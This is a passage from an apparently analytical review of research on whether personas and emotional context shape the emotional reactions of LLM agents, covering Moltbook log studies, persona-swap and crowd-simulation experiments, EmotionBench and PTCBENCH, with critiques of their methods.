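This overlap will be common. If the comment is within τ of the biography and the biography is within τ of the post, the comment is at most 2τ from the post. An agent can therefore be persona-consistent without also being conflict-resolving only when its comments are between τ and 2τ from the posts. The five types also omit the case where the biography and post are far from each other but a comment halfway between them is close to both.

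The classification depends heavily on the threshold, but Hasan and Shahid don't report its value. The agent in the example would be transformative at a threshold of 0.25 and aligned at 1.0.

The example also shows that emotional distance is a questionable measure of responsiveness. Comforting a frightened author is a reaction to the author's fear, but PSR counts the comment as evidence that the agent ignored the post and followed its persona. The comment would have counted as stimulus-driven only if the agent had sounded frightened too. An agent that comforts frightened authors and calms angry ones responds to every post it reads, but the emotion in its replies would rarely match the emotion in the posts.

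### Whose persona, and whose post?

Hasan and Shahid mostly treat the persona as belonging to the agent that writes the comment, but their formula for the reaction uses the persona of the post's author. Under that formula, a "persona-consistent" comment is one that resembles the post author's biography rather than the commenter's.

The biography may describe the agent's owner rather than the agent. Hasan and Shahid give the data field "x_bio" as their example, and *MoltNet* lists information about owners' accounts on X, formerly Twitter, as a key contribution of the same crawl. If "x_bio" is the owner's profile on X, it would be a poor substitute for the agent's persona, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the overlap between owners' profiles and their agents' biographies averaged only 1.9 percent.

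It is also unclear what the stimulus is. Hasan and Shahid put agents without posts into the "unknown" category, even though an agent can comment on other agents' posts without ever writing one. This suggests that the stimulus may be the agent's own posts. If so, a stimulus-driven agent is one whose comments sound like its posts, which would be evidence of a stable character, although the name implies the opposite. Their definitions of the distances don't settle this, because the caption of the table of types and the note beneath it match the distances to different pairs of texts.

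The formula has another problem. It gives the probability of a reaction, r, as

p(r | C, S, P),

where S is the stimulus, P is the persona and C is the emotion of the comment. But the emotion of the comment is also the reaction. If a model already has the answer as an input, it doesn't need the persona or the post. As written, the mixture model on the other side of the formula also has no term for how its centres and weights change with the persona or the post. It can describe how reactions are spread out, but not what either one contributes.

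Clearer definitions could fix these problems, but a short distance would still not show cause. A sad comment under a sad post might be a response to the post, or it might come from an agent that is always sad. Both texts might also be about the same server failure. Agents also choose which posts to answer, so a gloomy agent may seek out gloomy posts.

### Why so many texts look neutral

The classifier was trained on *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Annotators labeled the emotions in each comment and were told to choose neutral if they weren't certain that it expressed any emotion. A neutral label can therefore mean either "no emotion" or "hard to tell".

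Neutral is also by far the most common label. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 neutral comments among the 36,308 training examples with a single label, compared with 85 for nervousness and 39 for grief. A classifier trained on such data has many examples of neutral text to learn from and very few of grief.

SamLowe's own test results show these effects. On Reddit comments outside its training data, with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier detected 60 percent of fear cases but only 38 percent of optimism, 32 percent of caring and 13 percent of nervousness. It missed every case of grief, pride and relief, though there were few of these. About 31 percent of the comments it labelled neutral had no neutral label from the human raters. In the worked example, it would probably detect the fear in the post but miss the optimism in the biography and the care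 in the comment.

Moltbook is likely to be even harder. Demszky and colleagues kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks), but agents often write a hundred words or more. Agents may also express emotion differently from people. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on human writing were bad at recognising emotions in AI-generated text, while those trained on AI-generated text did much better.

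Another classifier might have given very different results. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four language models with human raters using the same 28 labels. Qwen3-8B used the neutral label 16 percentage points more often than people did, and Llama 3.1 8B used it 14 points less often. *MoltNet*, which used a language model to judge emotion on Moltbook, found that agents were neutral less often than human Reddit users and expressed more joy and trust.

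Some of the neutrality is probably real. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models on Social Media* (2025) reports that more than half of the language model Gemma's replies to emotional posts by people were neutral. That was an older model, and newer ones may behave differently. To find out how much of Moltbook's neutrality comes from the classifier, people would have to label a sample of its texts.

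### How much agreement chance produces

A large neutral category produces agreement by chance. Suppose that 60 percent of biographies, 50 percent of posts and 70 percent of comments are neutral, independently of one another. All three will be neutral in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21 percent of cases. The distances between them are then zero, so these cases count as fully aligned under PSR whatever the threshold. About a fifth of the data would seem to show agents reacting in line with both their persona and the post, even though their comments expressed no emotion.

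Chance can also determine which type is largest. Suppose 50 percent of biographies and 80 percent of posts are neutral, while comments stay at 70 percent. In 28 percent of cases, the post and comment will be neutral but the biography won't. In only 7 percent, the biography and comment will be neutral but the post won't. If the threshold is small enough to separate neutral from the other emotions, stimulus-driven cases will be four times as common as persona-consistent ones. These rates are invented, but they show that Hasan and Shahid's main result could arise simply because posts are neutral more often than biographies.

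A larger threshold doesn't help. Curiosity, one of the more common emotions on the site, is only 0.13 from neutral, so the two would count as a match even at a modest threshold.

Investigators can correct for chance agreement by measuring it and subtracting it. They keep every comment under its post but randomly give each agent another agent's biography, then classify all the agents again. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If 30 percent of agents are persona-consistent with their own biographies and an average of 29 percent are with random ones, the right biography adds only about one percentage point. The range of results across the repeats shows whether that difference could be due to chance. Shuffling the posts instead of the biographies gives the equivalent baseline for the stimulus.

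When biographies are shuffled among agents, each agent should keep the same borrowed biography for all its comments, because those comments are not independent. It also makes sense to shuffle only within the same community and the same few days, since conditions on Moltbook changed quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the check-in interval in the site's instructions to agents dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of the period that Hasan and Shahid studied.

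Shuffling can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the base model. If owners who choose a model that tends to produce cheerful text also tend to write cheerful biographies, the real pairs will match better than the shuffled ones even if the biography has no effect. Comparing only agents with the same base model would help, but only 1.5 percent of agents name theirs in their biography.

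### Does emotion spread from posts to replies?

Two other studies of Moltbook examined the link between post and reply without considering persona. One included a shuffled baseline, which leads to a different conclusion from the one emphasised in the paper.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, labelled almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. They used the most accurate of four classifiers they had tested on 300 hand-labelled Moltbook texts. Even with only three labels, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 39 to 84 percent.

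Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. Spam may explain part of this gap. According to *MoltNet*, 57 percent of the posts in Moltbook's first month were automated commands for trading a crypto token. A classifier would probably label these neutral, and agents have little reason to answer them. If Ben chaabane and colleagues' data includes many such posts, the ratio exaggerates how much attention negativity attracts.

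They then compared the tone of each reply with the tone of the post or comment it answered. The second row of the table shows the result after they shuffled the reply labels, which removes any connection between the two tones.

| Text being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Negative, with reply labels shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |
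| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Replies to negative texts are neutral about as often as replies in general: 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent in the shuffled data. There is therefore no sign that negativity makes agents more neutral, although Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude from the 53.4 percent figure that agents mostly neutralise negativity. The share of negative replies to negative texts is ten percentage points higher than chance, and positive texts also receive far more positive replies than chance would produce. The data fits a moderate form of emotional contagion, in which replies tend to share the tone of what they answer, on a site where about half of all replies are neutral.

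A small group of agents may account for much of the extra negativity. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative texts fell from 29.7 to 23.5 percent. The removed agents might have had unusually negative personas, but they might also have shared a base model or a task. The study didn't compare their behavior with their profiles.

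*MoltNet* used a language model to identify open hostility between agents. When a post was hostile, 13.7 percent of the comments beneath it were hostile too, compared with 3.6 percent otherwise. The share of hostile comments later in a thread was 25.9 percent when the first comment was hostile and 11.1 percent when it was not. Yet most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did receive were mostly neutral. Some of the apparent contagion could also be due to the topic, because a divisive one can make both the post and the comments hostile without either influencing the other.

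It is also uncertain how many comments are reactions to the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations, and it found no argumentative link between 64.6 percent of comments and what they answered. That figure probably overstates how many comments are not responses, since a "thank you" makes no argument but is still a response. But if many comments are generic, the average effect of a post on its comments will understate how strongly agents react when they engage with it.

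### Whether profiles predict what agents write about

*MoltNet* compares agents' posts and comments with their stated profiles by topic, not by emotion. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each post or comment is to its author's profile. It includes only profiles of at least 50 characters.

As a baseline, the researchers paired texts with the profiles of random agents and chose a similarity score that only 5 percent of these pairs exceeded. When texts were paired with the profiles of the agents that wrote them, 5.8 percent of posts and 11.0 percent of comments exceeded that score.

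*MoltNet* takes this to mean that stated interests don't drive the vast majority of what agents write. The result for posts is indeed barely above chance, but the result for comments is more than double chance, which suggests that profiles have some connection with what agents say to one another. The cut-off is also strict. The 89 percent of comments that fell below it are not necessarily unrelated to their authors' profiles, because a comment may miss the cut-off and still be closer to its author's profile than to most others.

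Zerhoudi and colleagues report a larger mismatch, in which 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their biography. This is weak evidence of whether agents followed their interests, because a single general community held 63 percent of all posts and was the only one named in the code examples that the site gave to agents. Most of the other communities covered nearly every topic, regardless of their name.

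They also found that biographies and posts shared only 2.3 percent of their vocabulary, but this measure is bound to be low for short biographies. If an agent used every word of a ten-word biography in posts with a vocabulary of 500 words, the overlap would still be 2 percent.

Topic is a poor guide to emotion. An agent that describes itself as a cheerful gardener might discuss only computer security, but in a cheerful tone. *MoltNet* would find a mismatch even though the persona had shaped the tone of every comment.

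### A better test with the same logs

A log study could get closer to the original question by measuring baseline and reactivity separately. The investigator would score the fear in each agent's comments on neutral posts (the baseline) and how much it changes on alarming posts (the reactivity), then check whether the agent's own profile predicts either better than a randomly assigned profile does.

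There should be enough text for this, at least for the busier agents. Ben Chaabane and colleagues' archive averages 73 comments per agent that commented. The fear score should measure intensity, so that mild worry and panic get different scores.

A positive result would mean that profiles contain information about how agents react, which would help predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour. It wouldn't show that the persona causes the reaction, because the base model, the agent's private instructions or a human writing through the account could explain both.

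## Changing the persona while the emotional stimulus stays the same

Public logs can't show that a persona causes an agent's reactions, because the base model or the agent's choice of posts may explain them instead. An investigator can rule out both explanations by writing two personas for one base model and giving it the same alarming message under each. Any difference in its reactions beyond chance then comes from the persona text.

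Psychologists can't assign personalities to people. Donovan and colleagues measured their volunteers' personalities, but they couldn't make half of the volunteers more neurotic. When researchers can assign a treatment, such as a drug, they do so at random so that the groups will be similar on average in every other respect. With agents, researchers can show every stimulus to every persona, on the same base model, as many times as they like. Apart from the persona, only randomness in the model's output can then make responses to the same stimulus differ, and repeated runs show how large that randomness is.

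One experiment in Durupinar's crowd study varied the persona while keeping the emotional stimulus the same. A neurotic persona changed both the emotional baseline and reactivity of one base model but had little effect on another.

### What else changes with the persona

Human subjects have a background before the experiment begins, but a model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about a character, and it may do so differently for each version of the prompt. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the usual price. When the stated price was higher, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. Perhaps as a result, simulated purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas about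 1,000 real people became less willing to buy.

Similarly, the word "nervous" might lead a model to portray someone younger, or someone who has been in a fire before. The difference in its replies would still be an effect of the persona text, but not of nervousness alone. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes the related point that if different wordings of the same change produce different results, the change has no single effect to measure. An investigator should therefore write each persona in several ways and check that the result holds across the versions.

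Gui and Toubia's remedy is to describe the experimental design in the prompt. That seems risky here, because the model may exaggerate the contrast between calm and nervous characters if the prompt reveals that they are being compared.

### One appraisal at a time

In Durupinar's simulation, the base model reads an agent's personality and circumstances in one prompt and returns an updated emotion. It also chooses the agent's facial expression, gesture, sound and movement, which the neighbours perceive. Durupinar calls this step appraisal, psychologists' term for judging what a situation means for oneself.

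In a crowd simulation, two personas soon face different stimuli because their behaviour changes what their neighbours do. Durupinar therefore also tested single appraisals outside the simulation. The character's neuroticism was either 0.15 or 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its other four traits were 0.5. It began in a neutral mood with no memories and saw a small group of people who were calm, alarmed, joyful or angry. The base model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responded 40 times to each of the eight combinations. The table gives the average responses, on scales from −1 to 1.

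| Scene | Valence, low neuroticism | Valence, high neuroticism | Arousal, low neuroticism | Arousal, high neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Alarm | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Joy | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Anger | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the alarm scene, the neurotic character's valence was 0.40 lower than the stable character's. This gap overstates the difference in how strongly they reacted to the alarm, because slightly more than half of it (0.21) was already there in the calm scene. The remaining 0.19 is the neurotic character's added reactivity, since its valence fell by 0.47 from calm to alarm while the stable character's fell by 0.28.

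The same subtraction works for the other scenes and for arousal:

| Scene | Valence gap | Present when calm | Added by the scene | Arousal gap | Present when calm | Added by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Joy | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Anger | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the joy scene, the stable character's valence rose by 0.12 while the neurotic character's fell by 0.05. This widened the gap between them by 0.17, but the gap alone doesn't show that they moved in opposite directions. The model's logged reasons suggest that, as the neurotic character, it treated the lively crowd as faintly threatening. In the anger scene, baseline differences account for 70 percent of the valence gap, so the persona made only a modest difference to how far valence fell.

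These numbers are quite repeatable. When Durupinar ran the same prompt again to compare it with other versions, the valence gaps were 0.20 for calm, 0.40 for alarm, 0.40 for joy and 0.30 for anger. Compared with calm, the alarm and joy scenes each added 0.20 to the gap, and the anger scene added 0.10.

However, the experiment used only one scene of each kind and two levels of one trait. Showing that the persona raises reactivity to alarm in general would take many different alarm scenes. More responses to the same scene would add little, since the neurotic character's valence there was −0.60 in all 40 responses.

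Durupinar also measured something narrower than a reaction in ordinary text. The model rated the feelings of the character it was playing, with the personality description in the same prompt. The study didn't test whether a message written by the neurotic character would sound more frightened to a reader.

### Checks on the prompt

When Durupinar removed the personality text, the gaps in valence and arousal between the two characters fell below 0.01 in every scene. This is expected, because the characters then have the same prompt and their average responses should differ only by chance. The result does confirm that the conditions did not differ in any other way.

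With no personality in the prompt, the alarm scene still produced a strong negative reaction, and the persona changed how unpleasant it was. For calm and joy, however, the persona determined whether valence was positive or negative.

Durupinar also rewrote the general instructions, once in plainer language and once in more formal language. Neither version changed the average valence by more than 0.06, and the difference between the personas remained. Describing the setting in the prompt also made little difference. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made the responses only slightly more variable.

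But these rewordings changed the instructions, not the description of the character. The simulation turns the five trait scores into a short character sketch, and the printed prompt shows where the sketch goes but omits its wording. That wording matters for the split between baseline and reactivity. If the sketch for high neuroticism includes a phrase like "overreacts to threats", the prompt specified the extra reactivity. If it only includes "often feels anxious", the model added the extra reactivity itself. Testing several versions of the sketch would show how much the reactivity depends on such phrases.

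### What the character feels and what it shows

A persona could also change how much emotion an agent displays without changing the emotion it reports. To test this, Durupinar gave both characters the same starting emotion in an unthreatening scene and recorded the expressions the model chose.

When the starting state was panic, the neurotic character frowned, moved in an agitated way and made a shielding gesture in all 40 of its responses. The stable character kept a neutral face, walked purposefully and made no gesture in all 40 of its responses. The results for anger were identical. The two characters barely differed when the starting state was elation or calm, except that the neurotic character usually walked purposefully when elated, while the stable one usually strolled. Neither character made a sound in any condition.

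Durupinar interprets the neutral face as masking. However, the model updates the character's valence and arousal in the same response that gives the facial expression. The stable character started out panicked but saw nothing threatening, so the model may have calmed it down before choosing its face. Comparing expressions only among responses with similar updated valence and arousal would help separate the two explanations.

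A persona can influence both how an agent interprets a situation and how it expresses the resulting emotion. Someone who reads only the agent's posts sees the combined effect. If a calm persona produces level-headed replies, it might have made the agent report less fear, or only write about fear more drily. The difference may not matter for a support agent, but it does if other software uses the agent's reported emotion to decide when to call a human.

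### The same personas on other base models

Durupinar repeated the single-appraisal test on three more base models. Averaged over the four scenes, the valence gap between the neurotic and stable characters was 0.32 for both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.08 for GPT-4o mini. The arousal gap was 0.34 for Gemini, 0.46 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o mini's average is small, but its pattern across scenes is unusual. Its valence gap was at most 0.01 in the calm, alarm and joy scenes, but 0.29 in the anger scene. Since there was almost no gap in the calm scene, nearly all of the 0.29 is reactivity. On this model, the neurotic persona wasn't gloomier in general or more afraid of alarms, but it reacted more strongly to angry people. The model did respond to the alarm, with an average valence of −0.49 in that scene, but its response was much the same whichever persona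 it had.

The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, often failed to respond in the required format, especially with the neurotic persona. Only 18 to 30 percent of that persona's responses were usable, compared with 68 to 100 percent of the stable persona's. An investigator who discards such failures without reporting them could be comparing an unusual subset of one persona's responses with most or all of the other's.

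All four are small or inexpensive models, so the results don't show how much a persona would affect the strongest current ones.

### From one agent to a crowd

The crowd experiments test whether these differences matter once agents react to one another. In one, 24 agents are in a building when an alarm sounds and can't tell whether it is an emergency, a drill or a false alarm. No agent starts out panicked. Durupinar varied the crowd's average neuroticism and ran the simulation 20 times at each level. "Panic" means negative valence with arousal above 0.35, and the percentages are shares of all appraisals.

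| Average neuroticism | Panic, whole run | Outward signs of alarm, whole run | Panic, start of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% | 33% |

The 30 percent figure overstates how frightened the stable crowd was. Most of those agents barely met the definition of panic, and very few screamed, fled or looked afraid. When Durupinar raised the arousal threshold to 0.55, the three panic figures became 13, 68 and 84 percent. The crowds ranked in the same order at every threshold.

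The experimenter changed only the persona, but the stimulus is the same only at the start. Agents in both crowds hear the alarm, but an agent in the neurotic crowd soon also sees frightened neighbours, while one in the stable crowd mostly sees people walking. The last column is closest to the effect of the persona on an individual, because the whole-run figures also include the agents' effects on one another.

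That addition can be large. In another scenario, Durupinar placed four panicked agents at one end of a long line of agents with average personalities. The others were in panic in 60 percent of appraisals when the agents could perceive one another's expressions, and in 9 percent when they couldn't. With GPT-4o mini, panic didn't spread in this scenario. The four agents meant to start it showed alarm in 3 percent of appraisals, compared with 98 percent on Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to react to.

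In another experiment, on anger, eighteen agents hurried toward a narrow gate, and up to four of them were angry provocateurs. Durupinar compared a crowd with average personalities to a disagreeable one. The table gives the share of appraisals in which agents other than the provocateurs showed each emotion.

| Emotion and crowd | No provocateurs | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, disagreeable crowd | 31% | 47% | 54% |
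| Anger, average crowd | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Fear, disagreeable crowd | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Fear, average crowd | 30% | 34% | 45% |

Each additional provocateur raised the share of anger by 5.4 percentage points in the disagreeable crowd and by 1.7 points in the average crowd, a statistically significant difference. But the disagreeable crowd was already 23 points angrier with no provocateurs. With four, the gap was 40 points, so the provocateurs account for 17 points of it.

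For fear, by contrast, the personas changed the baseline but not the reactivity. The disagreeable crowd was 27 points less fearful than the other crowd, both with no provocateurs and with four. Fear rose by 15 points in both crowds when the four provocateurs were present.

The anger result depends partly on how one measures change. With four provocateurs, the share of anger rose from 31 to 54 percent in the disagreeable crowd and from 8 to 14 percent in the other. The disagreeable crowd's increase was clearly larger in percentage points, but both shares grew by a factor of about 1.7. Percentage points seem more relevant to crowd safety because they correspond to the number of angry people.

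The differences also can't be credited to agreeableness alone, because the disagreeable crowd had lower neuroticism, averaging 0.35 instead of 0.5. Durupinar chose the lower value so that the agents would become angry rather than anxious. It probably explains some of the difference in fear, and it may have affected anger too.

### Is the model just following instructions?

These results could show a model acting out a stereotype on instruction rather than anything like a personality. Language models are trained on many descriptions of neurotic people as anxious, and Durupinar also instructs the model to base every decision on the character's personality, among other things. Durupinar acknowledges that the links between personality and emotion may reflect stereotypes in the training data.

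*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) supports part of this objection. Prompting three models to show high or low levels of six personality traits moved their self-reports in the requested direction every time. The paper calls this "legibility, not fidelity" because the models interpreted the trait words correctly but weren't shown to reproduce how the traits relate to one another in people.

In some simulations the instructions go further and specify the emotional reaction itself. Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, calculated each persona's baseline emotions from its Big Five scores, using weights they had chosen. They then adjusted negative emotions for a news event with the formula

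change = −0.25 × salience × stance,

where salience is how much the event matters to the persona, from 0 to 1, and stance runs from −1 for opposition to 1 for support. A persona with a salience of 0.81 and a stance of −0.965 gets an increase of about 0.20 in anger, fear, sadness and disgust. Its neuroticism makes no difference to that increase, only to the baseline. The fullest version of the prompt then included cues about the resulting emotions.

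This design can't show whether neurotic personas react more strongly, because the formula already determines whether they do. But the responses from the base model, GPT-4o mini, did not simply follow the formula. For the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the fullest prompt lowered average anger from 0.227 to 0.100, even though the formula raises the anger of everyone who opposes the decision.

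The objection matters more for some purposes than others. A company that wants to know whether a calm persona will keep its agent calm can predict this from the stereotype if the model applies it consistently. Researchers who want the agent to stand in for a person have more reason to worry, since real neurotic people may not match the stereotype.

There is also evidence that a persona can do more than trigger explicit instructions. *Consistent but Biased* simulated a hospital department that discussed 20 spinal surgery cases. The medical evidence was identical in every run, and only the persona text for the department's chair and deputy changed. One version of each persona gave rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly. The other described only traits and motives, without mentioning treatment, tests or how to run the meeting.

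Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs. With rules, this rose to 93 percent for an autocratic chair and fell to 2 percent for an avoidant one. With traits alone, the figures were 77.5 and 15 percent, so the two changes were 57 and 76 percent as large as with rules. The model must have inferred much of the behaviour, because the description never mentioned surgery.

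However, its inferences were selective. The autocratic chair's description included a tendency to stop weighing evidence after forming a view, yet that chair left warning signs unaddressed no more often than a chair without a persona. This result is about medical decisions, but emotional personas might affect behavior just as unevenly. For example, an agent described as irritable and quick to forgive might show only one of those traits.

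The experiment counters the claim that a persona works only as a list of instructions. The agent could still be relying on stereotypes, because "anxious people put off decisions" is also a stereotype.

Other evidence suggests that explicit action words in a persona matter a great deal. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested ten personas in three games that offered the same kinds of action but had different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft. They then rewrote a sociable persona, replacing "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases like "dialogic sense-making". The consistency of its behaviour across the games, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

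That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation of 0.22 was within the range that randomly shuffled persona labels produced. The academic phrasing may also have been harder for the model to interpret. But a second persona's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite. Durupinar's agents choose from a menu that includes a fearful face, so the word "fearful" in a sketch might affect their choices partly by matching that option.

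The results for GPT-4o mini complicate the sceptic's explanation. The model can surely describe the stereotype of a neurotic person, yet the stereotype hardly affected its responses in three of the four scenes. Knowledge of a stereotype and an instruction to act in character are not always enough to produce a persona effect. How the model weighs the persona against the scene must also matter.

### A case where personas barely differed

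A larger experiment with a different emotional task found very little difference between personas. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had the base model Qwen3-VL 8B rate 50 photographs of urban scenes on a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive). They created 24 personas by combining gender, high or low income, progressive or conservative politics, and an analytical, empathetic or pragmatic personality. Fifty agents with each persona rated every photograph, giving nearly 60,000 ratings.

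On average, 87 percent of agents with the same persona gave a photograph the same rating. This agreement is weak evidence of a stable character, because the agents had identical prompts and a temperature of only 0.1, which made them more like repeated runs of one agent than fifty people with similar backgrounds.

Differences between the personas accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Income had the largest effect, with an average rating of −0.32 for low-income personas and −0.04 for high-income ones. Empathetic personas averaged −0.08, analytical ones −0.21 and pragmatic ones −0.25. Politics made a difference of only 0.10, and da Silva and colleagues detected no difference by gender.

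The income gap is 7 percent of the scale's width, and the largest personality gap is about 4 percent. The valence gap in Durupinar's alarm scene is larger, at 20 percent of its scale. The personas may explain much of this difference. Da Silva and colleagues used bare labels such as "Personality archetype: Analytical", and none of their attributes is as closely tied to emotion as neuroticism. The agents also judged a photograph instead of reporting a character's feelings, and people with different temperaments may agree that a street full of rubble looks bad.

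The model chose one of the two extreme ratings 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.3 percent for people. This could have hidden some differences between personas, because a persona that made a scene seem slightly less pleasant would often leave the rating unchanged. The photographs were also chosen to range from clearly negative to clearly positive, so they were bound to account for most of the variation. Personas might still differ noticeably on ambiguous photographs.

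Having a persona may have mattered more than which persona it was. Without one, the same model gave extreme ratings only 65 to 66 percent of the time, and its ratings agreed with people's at least as well. But da Silva and colleagues had replaced the persona with an instruction to be impartial and objective, which could have encouraged neutral ratings. A prompt with neither a persona nor that instruction would be a better control.

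The study therefore limits Durupinar's result more than it contradicts it. To find out which difference matters, an investigator could have one model rate the same photographs using personas built from demographic labels, personality labels and fuller sketches of emotional temperament. Comparing the personas on neutral and distressing photographs separately would also show whether any difference was in baseline or reactivity, which can't be seen in an average over all 50 photographs.

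## Changing the emotional context while the persona stays the same

An investigator can also keep the persona and base model the same and change only what happens to the agent. The investigator measures the agent's emotion before and after, and any difference beyond chance should come from the situation. However, an emotional situation can also change how the agent answers a personality questionnaire, so the persona can seem to change even though the investigator meant to hold it fixed.

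### EmotionBench

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known early version of this design, a test called EmotionBench, in *Apathetic or Empathetic?*. They took 428 situations from 18 psychology papers, covering eight negative emotions such as anger, guilt and jealousy. They told a model to rate its mood on 20 items, such as "excited" and "afraid", then to imagine being the protagonist of a situation and rate its mood again. In one situation, a boy deliberately kicks a ball at the protagonist and everybody laughs. People followed the same procedure for some of the situations and gave 1,266 responses.

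The positive and negative items have separate totals, each from 10 to 50. The table gives the averages for people and four of the seven models.

| Respondent | Positive mood before | Change | Negative mood before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |
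| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | −24.7 | 33.0 | +3.5 |

GPT-4's positive mood fell more than five times as far as people's, which looks like a wild overreaction. But the two ended up in almost the same place, at 22.2 for GPT-4 and 22.9 for people. The difference is in the baseline, because GPT-4 rated itself almost perfectly cheerful before anything had happened. (Its negative mood did end higher than people's, at 32.2 compared with 24.0.)

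Another problem with the baseline is that the model answers as the Assistant before the situation but as an imagined person afterwards, such as a parent who can't keep promises to their children. Some of the change may therefore come from switching characters. Having the model imagine an uneventful scene would give a better baseline.

Huang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewriting some of the situations to be positive or neutral. The model's negative mood was 10.4 points lower in these than in the original versions. Compared with its default mood, however, the model had shown no significant rise in negative mood. Whether a model seems to react can therefore depend on the baseline.

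GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered eight less direct questionnaires, and only its depression score changed significantly. Huang and colleagues took this to mean that the model failed to connect the situations with the emotions they cause. However, some of these questionnaires measure lasting tendencies, such as aggression and proneness to guilt, which a single bad experience shouldn't change much.

These models are old, but newer ones also differ in how they respond to emotional context. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared replies to patients with a brain aneurysm who feared either a rupture or the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85 percent of its replies about rupture and 40 percent of those about treatment, while GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either case. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with empathy in 28 percent of its replies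 about rupture and 48 percent of those about treatment, but it validated the patient's feelings later in the reply more often when the fear was of rupture (51 percent, compared with 38 percent). Scoring only the first sentence would therefore have made Claude seem colder to patients who feared a rupture.

### Life events and personality scores

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a situation changes a model's personality scores. Each model took a Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait from 12 to 60. It then read that it had been in a certain place for a while and was going through a certain life event, and took the questionnaire again. The six places included a bar, a campus and a workplace. The six events were childbirth, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and unemployment.

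They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, along with two frameworks for building agents, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o mini.

Divorce and unemployment had the largest effects. In GPT-4o mini, divorce raised neuroticism by 11.6 points, about a quarter of the scale, and lowered extraversion by 10.3 and agreeableness by 5.6. Averaged over the five traits, divorce moved this model's scores by 1.46 standard deviations and unemployment by 1.34. The other four events moved them by 0.26 to 0.30, and none of those individual shifts was clearly different from zero.

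Yu and colleagues conclude that models often react more than ten times as strongly as people. This comparison is doubtful because it measures reactions in standard deviations. Among people, a standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, but repeated runs of one model give nearly the same answers, and dividing by such a small spread makes any shift look very large. Gemini's extraversion, for example, supposedly fell by 18.5 standard deviations after divorce.

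The prompt also encouraged change by instructing the model to immerse itself in the situation and adding that the place and event might influence its thoughts. But it included the model's earlier scores, which may have kept the new answers close to the old ones. It's hard to know which influence was stronger.

Some of the results are unusable. In the detailed table of life events, the values for Claude and GPT-OSS are the human values multiplied by a nearly constant factor for each trait. Real measurements wouldn't follow that pattern, and the shifts given in the paper's text are quite different for both models. For places, the text and tables give opposite directions for some changes. The life-event results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini don't have these problems.

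The software around a model may matter too. Graduation lowered AutoGen's conscientiousness score by at least 16 points but had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini alone. Both used the same base model, so the difference presumably came from AutoGen's own instructions or the way it handles the conversation.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini personas with low, medium or high levels of each trait. After divorce, neuroticism rose by 6.2 points in personas that started low and by 3.6 in those that started at medium, but fell by 2.7 in those that started high. The researchers conclude that a high starting level weakens the reaction.

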